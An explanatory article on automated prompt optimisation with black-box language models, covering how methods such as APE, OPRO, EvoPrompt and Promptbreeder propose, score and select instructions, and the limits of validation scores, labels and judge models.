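# Automated prompt optimisation with language models: how the search works, and how far a validation score can steer a black-box model

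## Background: steering a model through its instructions

Automated prompt optimisation adapts a language model to a task by searching for better instructions, without changing the model itself. One language model writes many versions of an instruction, a second model (or the same one) tries each version on examples with known answers, and a program keeps whichever version scores best.

### Models, prompts and system prompts

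A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training text well. The result is called a base model. Most models that people use have also had instruction tuning, which is further training that makes them carry out a request rather than continue it as text.

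The prompt is the text that the model receives. Suppose an online shop wants its incoming emails sorted into refunds, deliveries and everything else. The prompt for each email would contain an instruction, perhaps a few emails already sorted as examples, and then the email itself. The instruction stays the same from one email to the next, and prompt optimisation changes this fixed part. Commercial services usually put the fixed part in a separate system prompt, which the business writes and which comes before anything a user types. One sample request in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has a system prompt that sets up a Python coding assistant and a separate user message that asks how to sort a list.

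### What a customer can change

Most customers reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The weights stay on the servers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls such models closed-weight. The customer has black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs. Both works are about auditing, but the definition also fits customers.

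Besides the text, many APIs have let customers control sampling settings, mainly temperature, which affects how the model picks each token from its probabilities. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. These settings are largely unavailable in the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related parameters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove temperature unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra does not have. Developers can still adjust the effort level, which is roughly how much the model reasons before it answers.

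In its guide, OpenAI also tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each token was. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes access to these figures as grey-box, meaning that it gives a partial view of the model's internals. Customers of these flagship models therefore have close to pure black-box access. They also cannot make the model always give its most probable answer, so the same prompt can score differently on two runs over the same examples.

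The other ways of adapting a model need more than the ability to send it text. Fine-tuning continues the training on the customer's own examples, shifting the weights towards the answers in them. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses a procedure that rates the model's outputs and makes highly rated ones more probable. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Every token enters the model as a list of numbers, and a soft prompt is a handful of such lists that correspond to no actual words. Finding them requires gradients, which are calculated inside the model and show how a small change in each number would change the error. Someone who can only send text cannot compute the gradients or submit the resulting lists. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, therefore rule out soft prompts where only API access is available.

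Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because a developer can run it on a customer's behalf without handing over the weights. (*Expanding External Access* classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* classes it as full, white-box access.) But the option is becoming less available. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

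Prompt search needs only text in and text out, so none of this affects it. Another advantage is that a person can read the result, as Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*. The shop's manager can look over a new system prompt before it goes live, which isn't possible with a soft prompt.

### Why wording is worth searching over

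Searching for a better instruction is worthwhile only if some clear instructions work much better than others. Yang and colleagues found striking evidence that instructions can differ this way. They tested PaLM 2-L, a Google base model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with 1,319 test questions.

| Text given to PaLM 2-L | Test questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 |
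| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5 |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4 |

The third text roughly combines the first two, but it scores 22 points below the first and 11 below the second. Luck in the choice of test questions does not plausibly explain these gaps, because the test has 1,319 questions and the standard error of each score is below 1.4 points. The experimenters also ran the model at temperature zero.

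This result is historical and shouldn't be read as a fact about current models. PaLM 2-L had no instruction tuning, and the experimenters put the text at the start of the model's own answer for it to continue, rather than giving it as an ordinary instruction. The API for Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a customer tries this, and Anthropic tells developers to use the system prompt instead. Even in 2023, the effect was much smaller on an instruction-tuned model. When Yang and colleagues tried the same four baseline texts, one of them empty, scores ranged from 34.0 to 71.8 on PaLM 2-L but only from 56.8 to 65.6 on its instruction-tuned relative text-bison, where the text came before the question.

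Researchers disagree about how sensitive later models still are to their prompts. Size alone does not seem to remove the sensitivity. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites measurements on the Llama-2-chat family in which scores varied slightly more across prompts at 70 billion weights than at 7 billion. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When five of these models classified single sentences and short news items, moving the instruction away from the text lowered every model's accuracy on both tasks, by 6 to 47 points. The same move made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks.

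Some of this may come from how the answers were marked. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and marked most of the answers twice, once by the usual rigid rules and once with a language model that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across the 12 versions of 0.28 under the rigid rules and 0.005 under the judge. Human markers largely agreed with the judge. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own set-up. Asking models to reason before answering seemed to cut ARC-Challenge accuracy from 70–90% to 10–20%, but most of the loss disappeared once they changed how the scorer looked for the answer.

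I read this as weakening the claim that models misunderstand paraphrases more than it weakens the case for searching.

 If the shop's software reads only the first word of each reply, then a prompt that makes the model open with a pleasantry is a bad prompt, however well the model understood the email. (Fixing the software may be cheaper than searching for a prompt, of course.)

Evidence on how much wording affects recent flagship models is limited and mixed. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes a check on GPT-5.5 with 240 video clips. Three variants of the prompt gave the same answer as the original on 82.5% to 91.7% of clips, while two repeats of the unchanged prompt did so on 88.9% and 90.0%. Changing the prompt therefore altered the answers about as much as repeating it, and the largest gain from any variant was 3.3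 points, well within chance. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of what models write, found larger differences. Across six wordings of one request, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. These averages are noisy, with only ten responses per wording, but one rewording raised the scores of both models and of GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which seems less likely to be chance. Wording may matter more when a task has no single right answer, but two small experiments cannot settle that.

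All these figures are also averages. In tests on four models, Sadrieh found that one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on every example. The interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability in per-example results. A search that picks the prompt with the best average can therefore pick one that does worse on some inputs than a prompt it rejected.

### Where the method came from

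People first found good prompts by hand. Kojima and colleagues, for example, published "Let's think step by step" in 2022. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) explains that working by hand is difficult because a plain request may fail where another wording would have worked, and users have little idea beforehand which wording suits a given model. Researchers had already tried to automate the work. From about 2020, gradient-guided methods replaced individual tokens in a prompt with others chosen using the model's gradients. These methods require access to the model's internals, and nothing in the procedure keeps the prompt readable. Other methods edited an existing prompt without gradients, by swapping or paraphrasing its phrases.

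The next idea was to have a language model write the instruction. Ramnath and colleagues credit Honovich and colleagues with the first version, instruction induction, which shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction would lead from one to the other. From "cat, cats" and "box, boxes" the model might infer "write the plural". Instruction induction doesn't check whether the inferred instruction works, and Zhou and colleagues added that check in 2022. Their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), has a language model write many instructions, tests them on the model to be steered, and keeps the one with the highest score. APE beat the method of Honovich and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues describe as APE without the search and selection, on all 24 tasks they tried. A year later Yang and colleagues introduced Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which also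 gives the writing model earlier instructions and their scores.

### The loop and its three sets of examples

These methods differ in many details, but they share a loop of four steps: propose, run, score and keep. The loop starts from a seed prompt, often one a person has already written.

1. A language model, the proposer, writes one or more new prompts. These are the candidates.
2. The task model, which is the model that the prompt is meant to steer, answers a set of examples under each candidate.
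3. A program compares the answers with the correct ones and averages the results into a single score for each candidate.
4. The program keeps the best candidates and either returns to the first step or stops.

The shop's seed prompt might be "Sort this email into refund, delivery or other." Given a few emails with their correct categories, the proposer might add that a complaint about a late parcel counts as a refund if the customer asks for money back. If the task model then sorts more emails correctly, the longer prompt replaces the seed. Every step runs through an ordinary API, and the same model can be both proposer and task model.

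The developer splits the labelled examples into three sets because the loop uses examples in two ways, and a fair measurement of the result needs some that it has not used. The proposer draws on the training set to write candidate prompts, and the validation set supplies the scores for choosing between them. The developer keeps the test set out of the search and uses it afterwards to measure the chosen prompt. With 300 sorted emails, the shop might put 50 in the training set, 150 in the validation set and 100 in the test set. A candidate that quotes a training email along with its category will get that email right, but this is no evidence of how well it will sort new emails. The winner's validation score also tends to be too high, because it won partly by happening to suit those 150 emails.

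Machine learning normally uses a training set to adjust a model's weights, but prompt optimisation uses it to adjust only the prompt. Published work does not always keep the training set separate from the validation set. Yang and colleagues, for example, set aside no validation examples by default. On GSM8K, they guided the search with the score on about 260 training questions, so their "training accuracy" served as a validation score. They did keep a separate test set. Training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy, but most of the prompts they found still beat the human-written ones on the test questions.

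## The objective: an average score on labelled examples

Suppose a firm uses a closed model to mark each customer message as urgent or not urgent, so that staff can answer the urgent ones first. Someone at the firm has labelled 100 past messages. With the seed prompt, the model's answers match 80 of the labels. The search then finds a candidate prompt with which the model matches 84.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
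|---|---|---|
| Seed right | 74 | 6 |
| Seed wrong | 10 | 10 |

The candidate fixed 10 messages and broke 6. Its score is higher, so it replaces the seed.

### The formal statement

Write p for a prompt, x for an input, y for its label and M(p, x) for the task model's output. A scoring function s compares the output with the label and returns a number, which for the firm is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The firm wants the prompt with the highest expected score over D, the distribution of messages it will receive:

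S(p) = E[ s(M(p, x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Zhou and colleagues stated essentially this objective for APE in 2022. It refers to future inputs because the search happens once, in advance. *UPA* (2026) explains that the winning prompt then runs unchanged on new inputs. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the expectation also averages over that variation.

Nobody can calculate S(p), since that would take every future message and its correct label. The search instead maximises an estimate, the average over n validation examples:

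Ŝ(p) = (1/n) · Σᵢ s(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard objective for optimisers that can only send and receive text. The firm's Ŝ is 0.80 with the seed prompt and 0.84 with the candidate.

Each term in that sum costs a rollout, meaning one run of the task model plus the scoring of its output. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, therefore add a limit:

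maximise S(p), using at most B rollouts

Testing 20 candidates on all 100 messages takes 2,000 rollouts. If B is 1,000, the firm has to try fewer candidates or test some of them on fewer messages. The GEPA formula also covers systems that chain several prompts together. It lets the optimiser change weights as well as prompts, so it also describes reinforcement learning, although GEPA itself changes only the prompts.

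### Kinds of score

The scoring function can take many forms.

| Score | What it needs | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The output and a correct answer | The right answer in the expected form |
| Log-probability | The model's probability for the correct answer | Confidence in the correct answer |
| F1 | The output and a correct answer | Finding the right items without adding wrong ones |
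| Unit tests | The output and a program that checks it | Passing those particular tests |
| Weighted composite | Whatever its parts need | The trade-off that the weights set |
| Grade from a judge model | The output and calls to a second model | Whatever the judge rates highly |

Log-probability is the only score that needs more than text from the task model's API. It can separate two prompts that both fail. Suppose both mark an urgent message as not urgent, but the model gives "urgent" a probability of 45% under one prompt and 5% under the other. Exact match gives both prompts 0, while their (natural) log-probabilities are −0.8 and −3.0. Zhou and colleagues thought this finer signal might help a search among poor candidates. They generated 250 instructions for each of 24 tasks and checked how well each score's ranking agreed with test accuracy. Exact match agreed more closely, so they made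 it their default. Log-probability also has no lower limit. A correct answer with a probability of 0.1% scores −6.9, so a single message can outweigh several others in the average.

OpenAI's withdrawal of log-probabilities from its flagship models may therefore do little harm to prompt search, though this evidence comes from 2022 models. Other developers have not always offered them either. In 2025, Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignored requests for them.

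F1 is useful when one answer is much rarer than the other. If only 20 of the 100 messages are urgent, a prompt that marks nothing as urgent gets 80 right, the same as the firm's seed. F1 combines precision P, the share of messages marked urgent that really are, with recall R, the share of urgent messages that the model marks:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The prompt that marks nothing has a recall of 0, so its F1 is also 0. This version of F1 isn't an average of per-example scores, because precision and recall are defined only for a whole set. In question answering, though, researchers can calculate an F1 for each example from the words an answer shares with the correct one.

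Switching between accuracy and F1 can reverse a ranking. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models used a codebook, a written set of labelling rules, to label 4,032 remarks by maths tutors. After a language model revised the codebook without expert help, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 53.1%, but weighted F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores weighted by how common each label is, rose from 0.536 to 0.547.

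Longer outputs rarely match a reference word for word. *From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) uses exact match for maths problems but BERTScore for summaries. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close the words of an output are in meaning to those of a reference. A summary with one wrong figure can still get a high score.

Requirements that a program can check need no reference answer. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses a benchmark of requests such as writing a summary of at least 300 words, and an output counts as correct only if it passes every check. The word-count check doesn't measure the quality of the summary.

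A composite score combines several measures when one is not enough. When Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that made a model truthful, some of the winning instructions led it to give answers like "No comment", which are true but useless. The researchers also scored answers on being both true and informative. On that measure, APE's instructions reached over 40%, against 30% for a human-written prompt. PUPA, one of the GEPA benchmarks, combines the quality of a reply with the amount of personal information that leaks to an untrusted model. The weights in any such sum determine how much a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. With equal weights, one more point of quality makes up for one more point of leakage, which a firm might not accept.

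A judge model can grade almost anything, but the grade depends on the judge. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used the same Llama 3.3 model to guide their search and to grade the final answers from 1 to 5, so their method, PDO, might only have learned that model's preferences. To check, they had four other models regrade a sample of the outputs on one task. PDO scored higher than its rival under every judge, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Its lead is therefore probably not due to a quirk of Llama 3.3, although the judges could still share a bias. In a small check with 20 examples and ten human raters, 87% of the raters on average agreed with Llama 3.3 about which output was better.

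### What the objective takes for granted

Choosing the prompt with the highest Ŝ gives the firm what it wants only if several things hold.

The score depends on correct labels, but two members of staff may well disagree about whether "My order hasn't come and I fly tomorrow" is urgent. In the project that He and colleagues studied, two experts labelled each remark separately and then resolved their disagreements, settling about 4,000 remarks in six months. They accepted more than one label for 6.1% of the remarks, but the evaluation counted only the first one recorded, so a model could lose a point for an answer that the experts had accepted. When the experts later changed the rules, they did not update the labels they had already settled. If labels contain a consistent mistake, the search will reward prompts that reproduce it.

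The score also has to measure what the firm wants. Suppose the model writes a one-line summary of each message for staff, but the score depends only on the urgency label. A candidate prompt could then produce misleading summaries without lowering its score. Searches sometimes go further and find prompts that raise the score by exploiting such gaps.

Averaging treats every error as equally bad. The candidate's 10 fixes might all be routine questions that the seed had marked urgent, and the 6 messages it broke might all be emergencies that staff will now see too late. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the fixes prevent 10 units of harm and the new errors add 60. The firm should then keep the seed, despite its lower score. New prompts fix some errors and introduce others often enough that Kulin and colleagues designed their method to limit this, by revising a prompt's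 weak segments and preserving its strong ones. An average can also hide a group of customers for whom the new prompt is worse, so some researchers maximise the score of the lowest-scoring group instead.

Future messages need to resemble the labelled ones. If the firm collected its 100 messages in summer and starts selling gas heaters in autumn, it has no examples of a customer reporting a smell of gas. Agrawal and colleagues include one benchmark, IFBench, that is designed to lack this resemblance: its test set has 58 kinds of instruction that don't appear in the training or validation examples.

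The score applies to one task model, and the firm doesn't control how long that model will be available. OpenAI lists some models as deprecated and gives 1 April 2027 as a shutdown date. When the firm has to move to a successor, the score of 84 will no longer describe the system it is running.

The validation set must have enough examples to tell candidates apart. The firm's choice depends on the 16 messages where the two prompts give different answers. If two of the ten fixes had been breakages, the prompts would have tied, so the 4-point gain could be luck. Published searches often use sets of about this size. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) splits 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between training and validation, which leaves 50 to 150 for choosing a prompt. Kulin and colleagues use 100. Liu and colleagues use 50 and accept an edit if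 the edited prompt gets just one more example right.

Finally, some prompt has to be able to produce the behaviour. If urgency depends on whether the customer has a premium contract, and the message doesn't mention it, no wording of the instruction will supply that fact. The gap between the seed's performance and the best that any prompt could reach is called headroom. It is hard to measure because a search may fail only because it was a poor search. Liu and colleagues ran seven optimisers on GSM-Hard, a set of maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, using Llama-3.1-8B as the task model. The seed scored 33.6%. With the same strong proposer, their own optimiser, aPSF, averaged 43.0%, while the other six ended between 31.1% and 35.9%. Those six results alone would have suggested that the task had almost no headroom.

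### Doing without labels

Labels are often the most expensive part of the procedure, and several methods replace them with comparisons. Singhal and colleagues' method asks the user only for a starting prompt and a written description of good output. A judge model sees the outputs of two prompts but not the prompts, picks the better set and explains its choice. A second model then uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. Removing the labels from the training examples left results close to the labelled ones on six of nine reasoning tasks. However, the method picks its final prompt by validation performance where a validation set exists, so these results may not show how well it works with no labels at all.

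Wu and colleagues use a different objective. For each pair of prompts, they estimate the probability that a judge prefers the first prompt's output to the second's on the same input. They then search for a Condorcet winner, a prompt that beats every other prompt more than half the time. If there is none, they pick the Copeland winner, the prompt that beats the most others.

When every answer is either right or wrong, a perfect judge that ignores ties will rank two prompts the same way accuracy does. The firm's candidate would win 10 to 6. With graded answers, the two objectives can rank prompts differently. Suppose that on 60 of 100 messages prompt A scores 4 out of 5 and prompt B scores 3, while on the other 40 A scores 1 and B scores 5. Prompt A wins the comparison 60 to 40, but its average is 2.8 and B's is 3.8.

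Having a model judge which answer is better avoids assuming that the labels are right, but it assumes that the judge can recognise the better answer. Wu and colleagues tested this on questions where two prompts had led to different answers. On a task about identifying geometric shapes, Llama-3.3-70B picked the correct answer 59% of the time, little better than chance, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so 87% of the time. With Llama as the judge, the prompt chosen without labels scored 11.4 points lower on the test set than the one chosen with labels. If each judge had the same accuracy on all 16 of the firm's disputed messages, the candidate would win about 8.4 of them on average with Llama as the judge and 9.5 with Claude.

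Ties are another problem, because when two prompts lead to the same answer, PDO's judge for multiple-choice tasks picks the one with the better reasoning. The firm's two prompts agree on 84 of the 100 messages, so the judge's rating of the explanations would decide those 84 comparisons and could easily outweigh the 10-to-6 result on the other 16. Comparing outputs still seems to work better than asking a model to grade each one separately. In tests with two judge models and four kinds of question, comparison led to a better prompt than separate grading in seven of eight cases.

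People can compare the prompts instead. In POHF, a method Singhal and colleagues describe, an algorithm chooses which pairs of prompts from an existing pool to show people, and their preferences decide between them. Wu and colleagues consider this impractical at scale, but it can take little work when a task has only two possible answers. The firm could run both prompts on 100 unlabelled messages and have someone judge only the 16 on which they differ. The firm would learn that the prompts differ by 4 points, but not that they scored 80 and 84. This assumes that the person knows which answer is right, and the number of messages to check grows as more prompts are compared.

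Where experts have to argue about the answer, a model's judgement may be a poor substitute for theirs. He and colleagues tried two existing optimisers on the tutoring remarks without any expert labels, and both produced worse codebooks than the original. A small amount of expert input raised accuracy from 53.4% to 64.9%. The researchers picked 120 remarks on which six models disagreed, and each of the two experts spent just under three hours labelling half of them and explaining their labels. A language model then used those explanations to revise the codebook. The codebook that the experts had spent six months revising themselves reached 57.8%.

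## Writing candidates from examples, past scores and existing prompts

In the tutoring project, the model that revised the codebook could read the experts' reasons for each label. Several well-known optimisers give the proposer no such reasons, only labelled examples, earlier prompts with their scores, or the wording of existing prompts. This material goes into the meta-prompt, the text that asks the proposer for a new candidate, and it limits what the proposer can usefully write.

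### Inferring an instruction from examples

APE gets its candidates by instruction induction, so its meta-prompt consists mainly of solved examples. The firm's meta-prompt might contain five messages, including "My flight leaves at six and I still have no ticket" (urgent) and "What are your opening hours?" (not urgent). The model might reply "Mark a message urgent if the customer has a deadline today." It could also reply "Mark complaints urgent and questions not urgent", which fits those two messages equally well, so APE can choose between the two rules only by scoring them.

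Zhou and colleagues built the meta-prompt in two ways. Forward generation puts the examples first and stops where the instruction should follow, so any language model can continue the text. Reverse generation leaves a blank where the instruction would normally go, such as before the examples, and needs a model that can fill gaps in a text. The distinction matters less than it did in 2022 because developers can now ask a chat model for an instruction.

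By default, APE draws 50 candidates and drops the weak ones early to save rollouts. On 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals and finding rhymes, its prompts gave InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, an interquartile mean accuracy of 0.810, compared with 0.749 for human-written prompts. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a few very easy or very hard tasks cannot dominate it. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the model dates from 2022 and each task can be described in one sentence.

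On six tasks, accuracy rose with diminishing returns as the number of candidates went from 4 to 128, and it reached the human level at 64. When eight OpenAI models each wrote 250 instructions, the larger models and the instruction-tuned ones wrote better instructions on average. On a harder task, though, even the best model went off-topic in about half of its instructions. Small models still produced some good instructions, which APE could find by scoring enough candidates.

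APE also has an optional second stage. It takes the highest-scoring instructions, prompts the proposer for variants with a similar meaning, scores those and repeats. This improved the pool as a whole, but the best instruction tended to stay the same, and the pool stopped improving after about three rounds. On six tasks, the extra stage helped slightly where APE had done worse than the human prompts and made little difference elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore left it off by default.

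This is likely because resampling adds little information. The proposer is given an instruction that did well and has to keep its meaning. If the firm's best candidate relies on the wrong rule, its paraphrases will too.

### Continuing a list of scored prompts

OPRO's meta-prompt has three parts:

- the 20 best prompts found so far, each with its score, in order from worst to best;
- three examples picked at random from the training set, with a marker showing where the new prompt will go;
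- a request for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

The program sends this meta-prompt to the proposer eight times at temperature 1.0, scores the eight candidates and updates the list. By default, it runs 200 of these steps. The proposer can write a new prompt based on what the high-scoring ones have in common. It doesn't have to edit any particular prompt or keep its meaning.

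Yang and colleagues published some of the jumps in score from a run on GSM8K, in which PaLM 2-L was the task model and its instruction-tuned version proposed the prompts.

| Step | Prompt | Accuracy on the search questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Let's solve the problem." | 60.5 |
| 2 | "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together." | 63.2 |
| 4 | "Let's break it down!" | 71.3 |
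| 5 | "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" | 73.9 |
| 6 | "Let's do the math!" | 78.2 |
| 107 | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2 |

Most of the gain came within about 50 candidates. On the test questions, the prompt from step 6 scored 76.3% and the one from step 107 80.2%, against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." With the instruction-tuned text-bison as the task model, the lead over the best human-written prompt was much smaller, 68.5% to 65.6%. These headline figures are also slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues reported the prompt with the highest *test* accuracy for each pair of models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, OPRO beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison.

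Yang and colleagues varied parts of the design one at a time to see which mattered, repeating each search three times on GSM8K and on a task about sports. Listing the prompts from worst to best worked better than the reverse order or a random one. They attribute this to a tendency of language models to imitate whatever comes last in their input. Including the scores in the ordered list also helped. Removing the examples made the results much worse, since the proposer then had little information about the task, but ten examples were not reliably better than three. With the total number of candidates fixed, generating eight per step worked best overall among the options from 1 to 16.

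The temperature had to be moderate. At 0 and 0.5 the proposer often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it more often ignored the list. Customers usually can't set the temperature of the newest flagship models, so using one as the proposer would require another source of variety, such as different examples in each call.

APE's resampling added little. Yang and colleagues tested whether OPRO's history adds anything over one large batch by having the proposer write 50 instructions in a single step, from a meta-prompt with examples and the starting prompt but no further history. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting prompt, which scored 60.8% on the test set, whereas OPRO had reached 76.3% after a similar number of candidates. On the sports task, the best of the 50 scored 80.0% and an OPRO prompt from step 4 scored 84.5%, a gap of about nine questions that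 could be due to chance. The GSM8K gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, though another batch of 50 might have contained a better prompt.

These results do not contradict APE's, because the methods and tasks differ. OPRO's proposer is given many prompts and can compare their scores, while APE's second stage only requests paraphrases. An example such as "cat, cats" makes the right instruction obvious, so the first batch will probably contain it. But you can't tell from a maths question that PaLM 2-L will do well after the words "Let's do the math!", so the search has to rely on scores to find that prompt.

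The proposer needs some skill to use the history. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested OPRO on GSM8K with each model proposing prompts for itself.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" (%) | OPRO's prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 24.3 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 39.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 |

For three of the four smaller models, the search produced a prompt that scored below one anyone could have written. The best prompt it found for LLaMA-2-70b was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with school maths. For LLaMA-2-13b, accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 31.2% across four versions of the meta-prompt's instructions, so a person still had to do some prompt engineering.

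The search can easily avoid part of this failure by scoring "Let's think step by step" alongside its own candidates, because it is then unlikely to choose a prompt 11 points worse. The experiment also used weak models as both proposer and task model, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the proposer. The safest lesson is to use a capable proposer even when the task model is small. This costs little because the proposer writes only a few short texts per step.

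### Mutating and combining prompts

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of solutions, make altered copies of the better ones and discard the worst. Traditional versions change a solution at random, which would soon turn a prompt into nonsense. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, had a language model make the changes instead. Suppose the firm's population contains these two prompts:

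- A: "Mark the message urgent if the customer needs help today."
- B: "Is this message urgent? Ignore capital letters and exclamation marks."

EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm then works as follows.

1. **Selection.** The program picks two parents at random, with chances proportional to their scores. Here it picks A and B.
2. **Crossover.** The proposer combines them, perhaps into "Mark the message urgent if the customer needs help today. Ignore capital letters and exclamation marks."
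3. **Mutation.** The proposer alters the result, perhaps to "Mark the message urgent if waiting until tomorrow would harm the customer. Ignore angry punctuation."
4. **Update.** After making as many new prompts as there were old ones, the program scores them and keeps the best half of the combined group.

The selection rule only weakly favours higher-scoring prompts. A prompt that scores 0.84 is only 5% more likely to become a parent than one that scores 0.80. It is therefore unsurprising that picking parents at random did almost as well, averaging 47.5 over two tasks against 48.2 with the selection rule.

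A second version, based on an algorithm called differential evolution, changes less of the text. The proposer finds where A and B differ, which here is A's deadline and B's warning about punctuation. It rewrites only those parts, perhaps as "within the hour" and "ignore swearing", on the theory that wording shared by two surviving prompts is probably useful. It works the new parts into the best prompt found so far, then mixes the result with one more prompt from the population. The new prompt replaces that last one if it scores higher. When Guo and colleagues let the proposer rewrite everything instead, accuracy at spotting subjective sentences fell from 75.6% to 69.9%, though a text-simplification score fell only from 46.2 to 45.7.

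When GPT-3.5 wrote prompts for Alpaca-7b, a small open model, differential evolution averaged 77.1% on seven classification tasks. The genetic algorithm averaged 76.3%, APE 73.8% and a set of human-written prompts 71.1%. About half of differential evolution's lead over APE came from one task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

EvoPrompt's meta-prompt contains no examples of the task, so the proposer can learn about the task only from the parent prompts. Yang and colleagues started EvoPrompt on GSM8K from two generic prompts, "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", and both its genetic algorithm and its differential evolution version made performance worse. On the sports task they started from prompts that named the subject, and differential evolution then found improvements, though less steadily than OPRO. Yang and colleagues invented OPRO, a rival method, and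 two starting prompts are a handicap for an algorithm that normally begins with a larger and more varied group. But Guo and colleagues' own results for EvoPrompt point in the same direction. On a five-way sentiment task, starting from the ten worst available prompts instead of the ten best lowered the genetic algorithm's score by 1.8 points and differential evolution's by 1.0.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the instructions for changing prompts. Each member of the population carries a mutation prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The program picks two members, scores them on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Sometimes it first has the proposer improve the mutation prompt, which might become "Rewrite the prompt as a single test that a new employee could apply." If the new mutation prompt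 produces a better task prompt, both survive. Crossover is cruder than in EvoPrompt, with a 10% chance after a mutation that another member's whole prompt replaces the new one.

Some of Promptbreeder's operators show the proposer a list of the current prompts without their scores, because in early trials the model made no sensible use of the numbers and copied entries from the list. In one variant, the program sorts the list from worst to best but tells the model that it runs from best to worst, because this false label made the new prompts more varied. Showing scores did help in OPRO's experiments, which also used PaLM 2 models, so their value probably depends on the rest of the meta-prompt.

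Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, above OPRO's 80.2%, but it applied two prompts in sequence to each question, which required an extra model call. The winning prompt was essentially the word "SOLUTION". That heading often comes just before a worked answer in ordinary text, which may be why it worked well with a base model.

### What the proposer's prior supplies and leaves out

A language model's training makes it far more likely to propose some prompts than others, and this built-in tendency is its prior. The prior is the main reason these methods work. Random changes to a prompt's wording almost always damage it, whereas nearly every prompt a capable model proposes is fluent and at least plausible as an instruction.

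*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) measured this benefit on a related problem, choosing settings for training an image classifier. Random search chose settings that left the classifier close to useless in 60% of its trials. A standard optimiser did so in 33% of its trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none of about 25. In all four of Li's tasks, most of the total improvement came from the first round of proposals.

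The same prior leaves things out. Suppose a proposer has probability q of writing a prompt of the kind the task needs. The chance of getting at least one in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 1%, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds about 39% of the time, which is why APE could get good prompts from weak proposers by sampling enough. That chance falls to 0.5% when q is 0.01%, and enlarging the batch is no longer practical. This second group includes unconventional prompts and prompts that depend on facts the proposer hasn't seen. If the firm treats every message from a hospital as urgent, the proposer is unlikely to guess that rule unless an example shows it.

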